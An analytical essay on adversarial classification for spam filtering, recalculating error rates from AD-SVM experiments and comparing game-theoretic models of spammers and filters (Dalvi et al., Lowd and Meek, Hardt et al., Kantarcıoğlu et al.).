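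For web spam, p can be inferred from the free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.7, which scored 0.606 at all five attack strengths. A classifier whose accuracy never changes is almost certainly giving every page the same label, so 0.606 must be the share of one class. *Local case-control sampling* puts the share of spam at about 60%, so p is 0.606 and the classifier flags every page. A free-range AD-SVM should fail this way when most of its training data is malicious. At f_attack = 1, the classifier with C_f = 0.7 had the highest accuracy of any in the web spam tests.

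The last three columns below are calculated from the published accuracies. Zhou and colleagues ran the standard SVM once alongside each version of the AD-SVM, so it appears twice.

| Web spam | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, f_attack = 0.5 | Accuracy, f_attack = 1 | False-positive rate | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate, f_attack = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, free-range runs | 0.874 | 0.644 | 0.427 | 16% | 89% | 51% |
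| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.727 | 0.463 | 33% | 90% | 76% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.732 | 0.436 | 20% | 73% | 69% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.617 | 0.572 | 84% | 102% | 91% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SVM, restrained runs | 0.871 | 0.659 | 0.428 | 16% | 89% | 54% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.699 | 0.435 | 19% | 92% | 63% |
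| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.748 | 0.444 | 24% | 94% | 74% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.772 | 0.454 | 28% | 94% | 81% |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.749 | 0.478 | 40% | 96% | 84% |

The restrained AD-SVM caught far more disguised spam than the standard SVM but also flagged far more innocuous pages. At C_ξ = 0.5, the detection rate under the medium attack rose from 54% to 81%, while the false-positive rate rose from 16% to 28%. Raising C_ξ to 0.9 increased detection by only about 3 more percentage points and false positives by another 11.

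Lowering the standard SVM's threshold would produce some of this improvement. Zhou and colleagues didn't try this, so we can't tell from their web spam results how much the AD-SVM's different weights contributed. A fairer comparison would hold the false-positive rate fixed, as Lowd and Meek did.

The calculated detection rate for C_f = 0.5 is 102%, which is impossible. The 84% false-positive rate in that row is too high, because a clean accuracy of 0.684 allows at most 80%, even if the classifier catches all the spam. Accuracy in the same row also rises from 0.617 to 0.658 as the attack grows from 0.5 to 0.7. Perhaps the classifier flagged everything when trained on some of the ten samples but not on others, which would make the averages unstable.

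The entry for C_f = 0.3 is irregular in another way, because its false-positive rate of 20% is lower than the 33% for C_f = 0.1 even though it assumes a stronger attacker. The 20% rate is consistent with the clean accuracy only because the classifier misses 27% of unmodified spam. Assuming a stronger free-range attacker therefore doesn't steadily raise false positives, at least in these runs. The restrained rates do rise steadily, from 19% to 40%, which makes them more believable.

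The calculation multiplies any error in accuracy by almost five, because 2p − 1 is only 0.212, so an error of 0.01 moves the false-positive rate by about 5 percentage points. The two SVM rows agree to within 0.001 at f_attack = 1 but differ by 0.022 at f_attack = 0.7. A difference of a few points between two false-positive rates therefore means little, but the gap between 16% and 40% is too large for such errors to explain.

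### Spambase and the cost of missed spam

On Spambase, the medium attack cut the standard SVM's accuracy from 0.881 to 0.742, but it cut the accuracy of the free-range AD-SVM with C_f = 0.5 only from 0.870 to 0.836. The same calculation, now with p = 0.394, gives a quite different pattern of errors.

| Spambase | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, f_attack = 0.5 | Accuracy, f_attack = 1 | False-positive rate | Detection rate, no attack | Detection rate, f_attack = 0.5 |
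|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, free-range runs | 0.881 | 0.742 | 0.586 | 9% | 84% | 49% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.817 | 0.593 | 6% | 79% | 63% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.836 | 0.591 | 7% | 78% | 69% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.815 | 0.598 | 4% | 61% | 59% |
| SVM, restrained runs | 0.884 | 0.761 | 0.591 | 7% | 81% | 50% |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.766 | 0.579 | 13% | 88% | 60% |
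| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.849 | 0.586 | 9% | 83% | 76% |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.839 | 0.597 | 4% | 65% | 66% |

False-positive rates stay between about 4% and 13% throughout. The most pessimistic classifiers have the lowest rates but miss more spam. With C_f = 0.9, the AD-SVM misses 39% of unmodified spam, compared with 16% for the standard SVM in the same set of runs.

The opposite outcomes on the two collections probably come from their class sizes. A very pessimistic AD-SVM tends to predict whichever label is more common in training, and most of the web pages are spam while most of the emails are innocuous. It therefore raises false alarms on the web pages and misses spam among the emails. Designers who train a very pessimistic AD-SVM on realistic data, where attacks are rare, should expect it to miss attacks unless they give those errors extra weight.

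Spambase is also the better evidence that the AD-SVM learns something useful. With C_δ = 0.5, its false-positive rate is within about 2 percentage points of the standard SVM's, yet it catches 76% of the spam under the medium attack, compared with the standard SVM's 50%. Lowering the standard SVM's threshold could not achieve this without flagging more innocuous mail, so the AD-SVM must weight the features differently. It may rely less on words such as "george", which spam acquires when it moves towards an innocuous email, but Zhou and colleagues don't report the weights, so this is a guess.

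The Spambase rates are less certain than the web spam ones. The two SVM rows give 9% and 7%, and p is also uncertain because the test half need not contain exactly 39.4% spam. If Zhou and colleagues split the emails at random once, a difference of 0.7 percentage points would be ordinary, and it would shift all the false-positive rates by about 3 points in the same direction. When checked against clean accuracy, none of the rates implies a detection rate above 100%. The order of the rates between 4% and 13% is uncertain, but errors of this size are too small to explain the gain of around 20 points or more in detection under attack.

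### "No loss" without an attack

Zhou and colleagues write that the restrained AD-SVM suffers no loss on web spam when there are no attacks. For accuracy, this is true at C_ξ = 0.1 and 0.3, but at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 the AD-SVM scores 1.6, 3.0 and 4.9 points below the standard SVM.

Even at C_ξ = 0.3, where the AD-SVM and the standard SVM have nearly equal accuracies (0.870 and 0.871), their errors differ. The AD-SVM wrongly flags 24% of innocuous pages instead of 16%, but catches 94% of spam instead of 89%. These differences offset each other in the accuracy only because spam makes up 60.6% of the pages. If it made up 10%, the same error rates would give an accuracy of about 0.78 for the AD-SVM and 0.85 for the standard SVM.

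Their claim about Spambase, that the AD-SVM loses nothing except in the most pessimistic cases, is more modest and better supported. The loss is about 1 point at C_f = 0.5 and at C_δ = 0.5. That is close to the noise, since the restrained AD-SVM scored 0.888 at C_δ = 0.7 but 0.874 at the less pessimistic C_δ = 0.9. The loss grows to 2.2 points at C_f = 0.7 and 5.7 points at C_f = 0.9.

Their advice on parameters fits some of these results better than others. For the restrained model, they recommend C_δ of at most 0.5 or C_ξ of at least 0.5. On web spam that means accepting a false-positive rate of 28% or more, and on the second synthetic dataset it achieves nothing. C_δ = 0.5 does well on both datasets where they tried it, but the recommended range also includes 0.1, at which the classifier loses 12 points on the first synthetic dataset when nobody attacks. For the free-range model, they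 recommend C_f of at most 0.3, which works on Spambase. On web spam without an attack, the classifier loses 11 points at C_f = 0.3 and 6 even at C_f = 0.1.

They also suggest starting from a value that copes with the attacks experts expect, then assuming stronger attacks until just before performance deteriorates. This is sensible if the designer measures the right kind of performance. On web spam, a designer who watched only clean accuracy would stop near C_ξ = 0.3 and not notice that false positives had risen by half. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's notes on Spambase call false positives "very undesirable" and report that a filter that must produce none lets 20–25% of the spam through. A designer who shares that priority should first set a maximum false-positive rate, then compare detection rates under attack at that level.

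The results don't support a stronger claim that three of the four researchers later made. In their 2019 survey, Zhou and colleagues write that assuming restrained attacks gives outstanding overall performance however severe the real attacks are. On web spam at f_attack = 0.7, the best restrained classifier scored 0.671, only 6.5 points above what a filter would score by flagging every page. At f_attack = 1, where spam pages were exact copies of innocuous ones and no classifier could have done well, the restrained classifiers all scored below 0.5. Kantarcioglu and Xi summarise the same work more cautiously in *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*. They say that the AD-SVM is more resilient than other SVMs to "modest attacks", which fits the results up to about f_attack = 0.5.

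### An attack that ignores the classifier

The test attack also doesn't respond to the classifier, although that response defines evasion in most of the literature. It uses a random innocuous target and moves all features toward it by the same fraction, whatever their weights. A spammer who knew the filter would pick the innocuous item with the lowest score. In the earlier example, a target scoring −3 instead of −1 would lower the spam message's score to −0.5 at f_attack = 0.5, and the message would get through.

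The difference is greatest at f_attack = 1, where a spammer can copy a page that the filter accepts. The detection rate is then zero unless the filter flags everything. On web spam, accuracy would be about 0.33 instead of 0.43 for the standard SVM, and about 0.28 instead of 0.45 for the restrained AD-SVM with C_ξ = 0.5. The standard SVM would then rank above the AD-SVM instead of below it, because both would miss all the spam and differ only in their false positives.

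At lower attack strengths, the ranking could go either way. An attacker who knows the weights would do more damage to every classifier in the tests, but the AD-SVM trained against this kind of attacker, so its lead over the standard SVM might grow. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) describes how to run such a test using gradient descent, which changes an item in small steps, each chosen to help the attack.

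*Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients* (Wu, Hu and Gu, 2021) tested the free-range AD-SVM, with C_f = 0.1, against attacks aimed at the trained classifier, using images instead of spam. Under the two strongest attacks, the AD-SVM scored lower than an SVM with no defence in three of four comparisons. It scored 48.8% and 50.0% in telling cars from trucks, compared with 47.3% and 52.8% for the undefended SVM, and 87.3% and 88.4% in telling handwritten 0s from 4s, compared with 89.4% and 91.9%. Under a simple one-step attack on the vehicle images, it scored higher than the undefended SVM, with 70.0% compared with 65.1%.

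This comparison puts the AD-SVM at some disadvantage. The undefended SVM could draw curved boundaries, while the AD-SVM could draw only straight ones, which probably explains why the AD-SVM was also slightly less accurate on unmodified images. Wu and colleagues also let the attacker change items of either class, whereas the AD-SVM protects only one. None of these studies tested the AD-SVM on spam against an attacker who knows its weights, which is the case it was designed for.

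## An attacker who pays for each change

The AD-SVM's attacker incurs no cost for changes within its limit. Eight years earlier, *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) modelled an attacker who incurs a cost for every change and disguises an item only when the gain exceeds the cost. This model needs no separate limit on changes, because a change that would ruin the item can be given a very high cost.

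### Two sets of payoffs

Write U_A(−, +) for what the attacker receives when the classifier labels a malicious item innocuous, with the classifier's verdict first and the true class second. W(x, x′) is the cost of turning item x into x′, which is the sum of the costs of the individual feature changes. If A(x) is the item that the attacker sends in place of x, the attacker chooses A to maximise the average of

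U_A(verdict on A(x), true class) − W(x, A(x)).

Innocuous items don't change, so A(x) = x for them. The classifier's owner maximises the average of U_C(verdict on A(x), true class), minus the cost of measuring the features the classifier uses. That cost is negligible for spam, but Dalvi and colleagues point out that it can be large in counter-terrorism, where collecting the data may take many staff.

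In the spam tests, the attacker scores 20 for each spam message delivered and nothing otherwise. The filter's owner scores 1 for each correct decision and loses 1 for each missed spam message. For each false positive, the owner loses 10, 100 or 1,000, depending on the test. The game is not zero-sum, because a false positive is the owner's worst outcome but doesn't change the attacker's score.

The filter is naive Bayes, and its score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam:

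score(x) = ln [P(+) / P(−)] + Σ_i ln [P(x_i | +) / P(x_i | −)].

Each term of the sum is the log-odds of one feature. The owner does best to flag a message when the odds of spam exceed

[U_C(−, −) − U_C(+, −)] / [U_C(+, +) − U_C(−, +)].

With a false-positive penalty of 10, this ratio is 11/2, so the filter flags a message only if the probability that it is spam is above about 85%. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise this threshold to about 98% and 99.8%.

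### The cheapest disguise

Suppose the filter flags a message x whose score exceeds the threshold by some gap. The spammer needs the set of changes with the lowest total cost that reduces the score by at least that gap. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage of x, or MCC(x).

Finding the lowest-cost set of changes that lowers the score enough is a form of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items of different values and weights to get the most value within a weight limit. Here, a change's value is the fall in score and its weight is its cost. Picking the changes with the best ratio of value to cost first doesn't always find the lowest-cost set. If the score must fall by 3, a spammer might have two words that each lower it by 2 at a cost of 4, and a third that lowers it by 3.2 at a cost of 7. The first two have the better ratio, but the spammer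 would need both, at a total cost of 8, while the third is enough alone.

The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues avoid this difficulty by rounding the log-odds to whole units. Their algorithm takes the features one at a time, finds the lowest-cost way to close each possible remaining gap, and stores the answers for reuse. Its running time is at most proportional to the gap in rounded units times the total number of values that the features can take. When every added word costs the same, the spammer can skip this search and add the most innocuous words first.

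The spammer's gain from evasion is G = U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +), and the best strategy is:

- If the filter flags x and W(x, MCC(x)) < G, send MCC(x).
- Otherwise, send x unchanged.

### An example with three words

Suppose half of all mail is spam and the two kinds of error are equally bad, so the filter flags every message with a score above zero. The filter looks for three words. The spammer is advertising something free and won't remove "free", but can add either of the other two words at a cost of 1 each.

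| Word | Spam containing it | Innocuous mail containing it | Log-odds if present | Log-odds if absent | Fall in score from adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 80% | 10% | 2.08 | −1.50 | – |
| meeting | 10% | 50% | −1.61 | 0.59 | 2.20 |
| thanks | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | 0.47 | 1.39 |

A message with "free" but neither "meeting" nor "thanks" scores 2.08 + 0.59 + 0.47 = 3.14. Adding "meeting" lowers the score to 0.94 and adding "thanks" lowers it to 1.75, so neither is enough alone. With both, the score is −0.45 and the message passes, at a cost of 2. If G = 3, the spammer adds both words. If G = 1.5, the spammer sends the message unchanged and the filter catches it, but the spammer would still add the missing word to any message that already contains one of the two.

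### The classifier's reply

The filter's owner now works out what spam will look like after the spammer has disguised it. The class sizes and the distribution of innocuous mail stay the same, so only P(x | +) needs replacing. The new distribution is

P_A(x′ | +) = (the sum of P(x | +) over all other messages x that the spammer turns into x′) + I(x′) P(x′ | +).

I(x′) is 1 if the spammer would leave x′ unchanged, either because it already passes the filter or because disguising it costs too much, and 0 otherwise. The adversary-aware filter applies the same decision rule as before, with P_A in place of P.

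The next table applies this to the example. When the two classes are the same size and both kinds of error are equally bad, the filter flags a message type if it makes up a larger share of spam than of innocuous mail.

| Words in the message | Share of innocuous mail | Share of spam, undisguised | Share of spam, G = 3 | Share of spam, G = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free | 2.5% | 57.6% | 0% | 57.6% |
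| free, meeting | 2.5% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| free, thanks | 2.5% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| free, meeting, thanks | 2.5% | 1.6% | 80% | 22.4% |
| No "free" (four types) | 90% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Naive Bayes flags the first three types, with a false-positive rate of 7.5%. It detects 78.4% of spam before the attack and none after an attack with G = 3. The adversary-aware filter for G = 3 flags only the fourth type and catches 80% of the disguised spam, with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. For G = 1.5, the filter also has to flag messages with "free" alone, which raises the false-positive rate to 5%. The rate is lower against the spammer with more to gain because that spammer disguises more of the spam that would otherwise resemble suspicious innocuous mail.

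A real filter has too many features for anyone to list every message the spammer might turn into x′, so in their experiments Dalvi and colleagues counted only messages that differ from x′ in a single feature. This gives a lower bound on the sum. In the example with G = 3, using the bound reduces the estimated share of spam in the fourth type from 80% to 22.4%, but the filter still flags that type. When the bound does change the filter's decision, the filter always passes a message it would otherwise have flagged.

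The derivation assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the training data contain spam as spammers would write it if no filter existed. Dalvi and colleagues admit that the first assumption is unlikely to hold in practice, though they think rough guesses at the payoffs are plausible. The second assumption may be just as hard to satisfy, since most spam that a filter's owner can collect was written to get past some filter.

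### Results on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 messages from a moderated mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages. Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues built it in *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, where they also related the penalty for a false positive to what the filter does with the messages it flags. If the filter deletes them, they considered it reasonable to count one lost legitimate message as 999 missed spam messages. If it returns them and asks the senders to try another address, counting each returned legitimate message as 9 missed spam messages may be enough.

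Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer three ways to change a message:

- **Add words:** each added word costs 1, so a gain of 20 pays for about 20 words.
- **Add length:** each added character costs 0.1, which allows about 200 characters.
- **Synonyms:** the spammer can only replace words with synonyms from the WordNet database, at a cost of 1 per replacement.

Each cell below gives the number of missed spam messages, then the number of false positives.

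| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, add words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, add words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, add length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Adversary-aware, add length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
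| Adversary-aware, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

When the spammer adds words, naive Bayes misses all the spam, while the adversary-aware filter misses one message fewer than naive Bayes did with no attack. The filter probably does so well because the spammer makes no more changes than necessary. Every disguised message uses the same few most innocuous words and scores just below the threshold, where the collection has few legitimate messages. The filter is less effective when the spammer substitutes synonyms. At a penalty of 10, it misses 70 more spam messages than naive Bayes did without an attack.

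The false-positive rate falls in all nine comparisons, but the evidence is weak because the rate starts at no more than 2 in 2,412, or 0.08%, and the comparisons aren't independent. Nobody alters the legitimate mail, so at each penalty naive Bayes has the same one or two false positives in all three scenarios.

One message can matter a great deal at these penalties. The counts and payoffs give naive Bayes an average payoff of 0.54 per message at a penalty of 1,000 with no attack, less than the 0.67 from flagging nothing. Androutsopoulos and colleagues had also concluded that naive Bayes was not safe enough to use at a ratio of 999. The adversary-aware filter averages 0.89 under word addition. Almost all of its lead over naive Bayes without an attack comes from letting through one more legitimate message.

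A later experiment gives stronger evidence that false positives fall. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial classification*, extended the model to cover a filter owner who is unsure of the attacker's payoffs. They tested it on 100 random splits of Spambase, with a spammer who could add at most one word per message. Their filter had a clearly lower false-positive rate than naive Bayes and also missed less spam, even when naive Bayes was run on unmodified mail.

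### Presumed innocent

Both groups give the same explanation for the fall in false positives. A rational spammer would hardly ever send a message that the old filter flags if there were an easy way to disguise it. The new filter therefore treats such a message as legitimate when it arrives undisguised. This makes a linguist's email about a free conference less likely to be flagged.

The same inference causes the filter to miss spam from a spammer who doesn't disguise it. If naive Bayes flags a message that a spammer could afford to disguise, I(x′) is zero. The sum is also zero, because a spammer who follows the model never turns a message into one that naive Bayes flags. P_A(x′ | +) is therefore zero, and the adversary-aware filter passes the message however blatant it is. In the three-word example with G = 3, the filter catches 80% of spam from a spammer who follows the model, but only 1.6%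 from one who changes nothing.

Dalvi and colleagues did not test the adversary-aware filter on undisguised spam, but their counts imply a similar failure. At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes catches 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and none after word addition, so disguising all 387 is worthwhile for the spammer. If the spammer sends them undisguised, and both filters use the same features, the equation implies that the adversary-aware filter must let them all through. It would then catch at most 94 messages, or 20% of the spam, compared with 80% for naive Bayes.

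A spammer who has never heard of the filter, or who sends old messages from a template, will do better than one who optimises against it. Real mail comes from many senders, and Dalvi and colleagues list multiple adversaries and suboptimal ones as problems for future work.

A designer can guard against the failure by assuming that some share q of the spam arrives undisguised. In the example, messages with "free" alone then make up 57.6% × q of all spam, and the filter flags them again once q exceeds about 4.3%. At q = 5%, the filter catches 59% of the undisguised spam, but its false-positive rate doubles from 2.5% to 5%. Much of the reduction in false positives depends on the designer being nearly certain that spammers will act rationally.

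### Repeated rounds

In the example, a spammer who understands that the new filter flags only the fourth type does best to add nothing. If the filter's owner expects that, the best filter is naive Bayes again, and the spammer goes back to adding both words. If each side keeps choosing its best reply, the pair cycles between these two states.

Dalvi and colleagues found a cycle on Ling-Spam too. In each round of their repeated game, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the verdicts of the latest filter and computed the best disguises against that model. The filter's owner, who knew the model, replied with a new adversary-aware filter. These filters did much better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but their average payoff kept alternating between two values.

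They traced the alternation to the added words. After one round, the most innocuous words appear in so much spam that they stop looking innocuous, and the spammer drops them in the next round. The words become rare in spam again, which makes them attractive in the following round.

The filter has an advantage in this game because it always responds to the current attack, while the spammer responds to the previous round's filter. *Adversarial Classification* mostly analyses a single round. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) objects that this lets each player adapt only once, and looks instead for an equilibrium, in which the filter randomises.

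### Learning the filter by trial and error

Spammers seldom know a filter's weights. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) call the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and study an attacker who can only submit items and observe the verdicts. The attacker starts with one item that the classifier flags and one that it passes. The attacker also has an ideal item, such as the most persuasive version of an advertisement, and each departure from it carries a penalty. The goal is to find an item that passes with close to the lowest possible penalty, without necessarily learning the whole classifier.

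For a linear classifier with continuous features, the attacker can do this in four steps:

1. Change the flagged item into the passing one, a feature at a time. The verdict must flip at some point, which reveals a feature that matters and the direction in which it counts.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the item lies almost exactly on the threshold.
3. From there, move each other feature until the verdict flips. The distance shows how heavy its weight is.
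4. Starting from the ideal item, change only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost, until the item passes.

Lowd and Meek proved that this comes within any chosen percentage of the minimum cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The last step is almost the opposite of a free-range attack, because an attacker whose cost is proportional to distance puts the whole change into one feature, while the free-range attacker moves every feature that has a weight. The single-feature attack needs a feature that can move far enough, and a valid range may rule that out.

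The problem is harder when a filter records only whether each word is present, as word filters often do. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is then NP-complete. If all changes cost the same, the attacker can still find a disguise with at most twice the minimum number of changes. The attacker starts from a message that passes, undoes any unnecessary change, and replaces any two changes with one wherever the message still passes. If a disguise with fewer than half as many changes existed, at least one of its changes would do more to get the message through than some pair of the current ones, so the attacker could still make a replacement.

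Lowd and Meek tried this on the two Hotmail filters from their work on good word attacks, with 1,000 runs for each filter and word list. The results below are medians.

| Filter | Words the spammer can try | Words changed | Cost relative to the minimum | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common words | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
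| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common words | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |

No successful run cost more than 1.5 times the minimum. The attack failed at the first step in 16.3% of the naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of the maximum entropy runs, because swapping words in the body of the message never changed the classifier's decision. Lowd and Meek expect that a real spammer could usually avoid this failure by starting from a different pair of messages.

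Their attacker pays for changes to the message but not for queries, and has no gain from evasion to weigh against the total cost. Adding a query cost and a gain would make the attacker more selective. If each word cost 1 and evasion earned 20, as in the Ling-Spam tests, the median disguise for the maximum entropy filter would be worth sending, but the median dictionary disguise for naive Bayes would not. The cost of queries could matter more. Sending 261,000 test messages to disguise one advertisement makes little sense, but the expense would be small for a spammer who reuses what they learn on millions of messages.

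### Strategic classification

The rule that an attacker changes an item only if the cost is below the gain also underlies a large literature on people who face automated decisions. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) describe a game in which a Jury publishes a classifier and a Contestant, having seen it, may alter their features at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to the Contestant and rejection −1. A Contestant who would otherwise be rejected therefore changes features only if they can gain acceptance at a cost below 2, which is the 2004 rule with G = 2.

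Hardt and colleagues group the 2004 model with zero-sum games, although its payoffs are not zero-sum. Their own model differs more importantly in that the Jury moves first and everyone can respond to the classifier, including people who deserve acceptance. For example, both good and weak students may buy books for show.

Their main result concerns separable costs, which have the form

c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}.

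Suppose a score costs 1 per point to raise and nothing to lower, and a lender would accept applicants above 5 if nobody could change their score. Applicants will pay for up to 2 extra points, so the lender should publish a threshold of 7. Everyone who starts above 5 then reaches 7, and nobody else finds it worthwhile to do so. The lender accepts the same applicants as it would if scores were fixed, but honest applicants between 5 and 7 have to pay to be accepted.

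This solution works only if the honest applicants respond. People who write ordinary email don't study the filter or adjust their wording. If innocuous items stay where they are, those between 5 and 7 become false positives.

For any separable cost, the best classifier is a threshold on c₂ alone. The labelled examples determine only where the threshold goes, so an error in the cost function affects every decision. The best classifier is harder to compute with other kinds of cost. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it closely is NP-hard in general, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the difficulty to finding a classifier that is only locally optimal.

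Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They used their judgement to assign the spammer a high cost for losing a web link or phone number and a low cost for adding words. They call the exact values "rather arbitrary", and they deliberately gave the algorithm different costs from those used to simulate the spammers' changes. The algorithm was still more accurate than a linear SVM, even when the simulated spammers made only small changes. Adding in the SVM's weights often improved accuracy further. Hardt and colleagues report accuracy but not false-positive rates.

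If the filter's owner moves first, the effect on false positives can reverse. In the three-word example with G = 3, where only spammers change their messages, the owner must now publish the filter before spammers choose their disguises. Spammers could use any message type with "free" that the filter passes as a disguise, so the most accurate filter flags all four. Spammers won't drop the word, and the detection rate is 80%, the same as when the owner moves last. But the false-positive rate is 10%, compared with 2.5% when the owner moves last and 7.5% for naive Bayes.

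## Where attacker and classifier settle

The cycles on Ling-Spam arose because each side responded only to the other's latest move. In *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) look for a point at which both sides would stop adapting.

Their example is a computer infected with malware that sends spam. A detector can raise an alarm whenever a computer sends more than a set number of emails a day. The malware's author can stay under that limit, but earns less by sending less spam. The detector's owner can lower the limit, but a very low limit flags too many legitimate computers. The two sides may settle where the infected computer sends as many emails as the detector's owner is willing to tolerate. If that still allows too much spam, the owner needs other evidence, such as a program's sequence of system calls.

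### The attacker's gain after refitting

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game in which the attacker moves first:

1. The attacker chooses a transformation T and applies it to the malicious items.
2. The classifier's owner sees the transformed items and refits the classifier to minimise the expected cost of its errors. Call the result h_T.

The attacker's gain is the expected profit from malicious items that still pass:

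W(T) = E[g(T, x) × I(h_T passes x)].

Here x is a transformed malicious item, g(T, x) is the profit it earns if it passes, and I is 1 if it passes and 0 if not. At equilibrium, the attacker uses the T with the highest W(T) and the owner responds with h_T. The attacker therefore plans for the classifier the owner will fit in response, whereas the spammer in the one-round model of Dalvi and colleagues plans only for the original filter. The equilibrium model assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that the owner refits the same type of classifier instead of switching to a new one.

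For a single feature, the profit function is

g = max(k − a|change|, 0).

The attacker's payoff is k for an unchanged item that passes, and each unit of change reduces it by a. With k = 1 and a = 0.2, moving an item from 1 to 4 leaves a payoff of 0.4.

In one set of simulations, both classes are normally distributed. Innocuous items have mean 5 and variance 0.64, malicious items have mean 1 and variance 0.36, and 35% of items are malicious. The attacker multiplies every malicious item by the same number T, which also multiplies their spread. Without an attack, the classifier gets about 0.2% of items wrong. The table shows equilibria calculated from these distributions, with k = 1.

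| Penalty a | Cost of a false positive, relative to a miss | Multiplier T | Attacker's gain | Malicious items missed | False-positive rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 45% | 5% | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 40% | 4% | 0.17 |
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0.64 | 64% | 0.3% | 0.23 |

Raising the penalty a from 0 to 0.2 removes about 70% of the attacker's gain but hardly improves the classifier. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues found that the error rate starts to fall sharply only beyond about a = 0.2, and that by a = 0.7 it is close to its level without an attack. A penalty that greatly reduces the attacker's gain can therefore still be too small to make a feature useful.

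Weighting false positives ten times as heavily cuts their rate from 5% to 0.3%, but the classifier then misses 64% of malicious items instead of 45%. A classifier tuned to avoid false positives lets through more items of both classes, so an attacker may not need to change much. For this reason, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues judge a classifier by its equilibrium error or misclassification cost, not by how much the attacker changes. Kantarcioglu and Xi add that heavily disguised items may be harmless when they get through. The error rate doesn't reflect this, since a bot that sends five emails a day counts the same as one that sends five thousand.

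### Searching for the equilibrium

W(T) seldom has a convenient formula, because the set of items that pass changes with T. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues estimate it by Monte Carlo integration. For a given T, they refit the classifier, draw a large sample of transformed malicious items, and average the profit over the sample, counting zero for items that don't pass.

To find the best T, they propose simulated annealing, which repeatedly tries a transformation close to the current one. The search always accepts an improvement. It accepts a worse transformation with probability

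exp[(new gain − current gain) / temperature],

and the temperature falls as the search goes on. A step that lowers the gain by 0.1 has a 37% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 0.1, but almost none at 0.01. The early steps can therefore escape a transformation that is merely better than its neighbours.

Searching for the equilibrium is slow because every step requires a refitted classifier and a new sample. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues tried every value on a fine grid for one feature. For several features, they mostly used a shortcut that finds the best transformation of each feature as if it were the only one the classifier used. In one test with two features, the shortcut gave an error rate of 0.123, close to the true value of 0.126. In another, it gave 0.034 when the true value was 0.056, so it can make a classifier look considerably safer than it is.

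### Choosing features by equilibrium error

Designers usually choose the features that best separate the classes in past data. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues propose choosing those with the lowest error at equilibrium, and compare three features to show why the two methods can lead to different choices. All the distributions are normal with a variance of 1, the innocuous class always has a mean of 1, and the classes are equal in size.

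The table adds error rates calculated from these distributions. The last two columns use multipliers of 1, 0.9 and 0.5, which reproduce the published equilibrium errors.

| Feature | Malicious mean | Penalty a | Error before attack | Equilibrium error | False-positive rate | Malicious items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 3 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 16% | 16% |
| X2 | 3.5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 14% | 12% |
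| X3 | 4 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 34% | 11% |

X3 separates the classes best before the attack but worst after it, because the attacker can change it without penalty. X1 has the heaviest penalty, and the attacker does not change it, but it never separated the classes well. X2 separates the classes best at equilibrium, so neither the initial error nor the penalty alone is enough to choose a feature.

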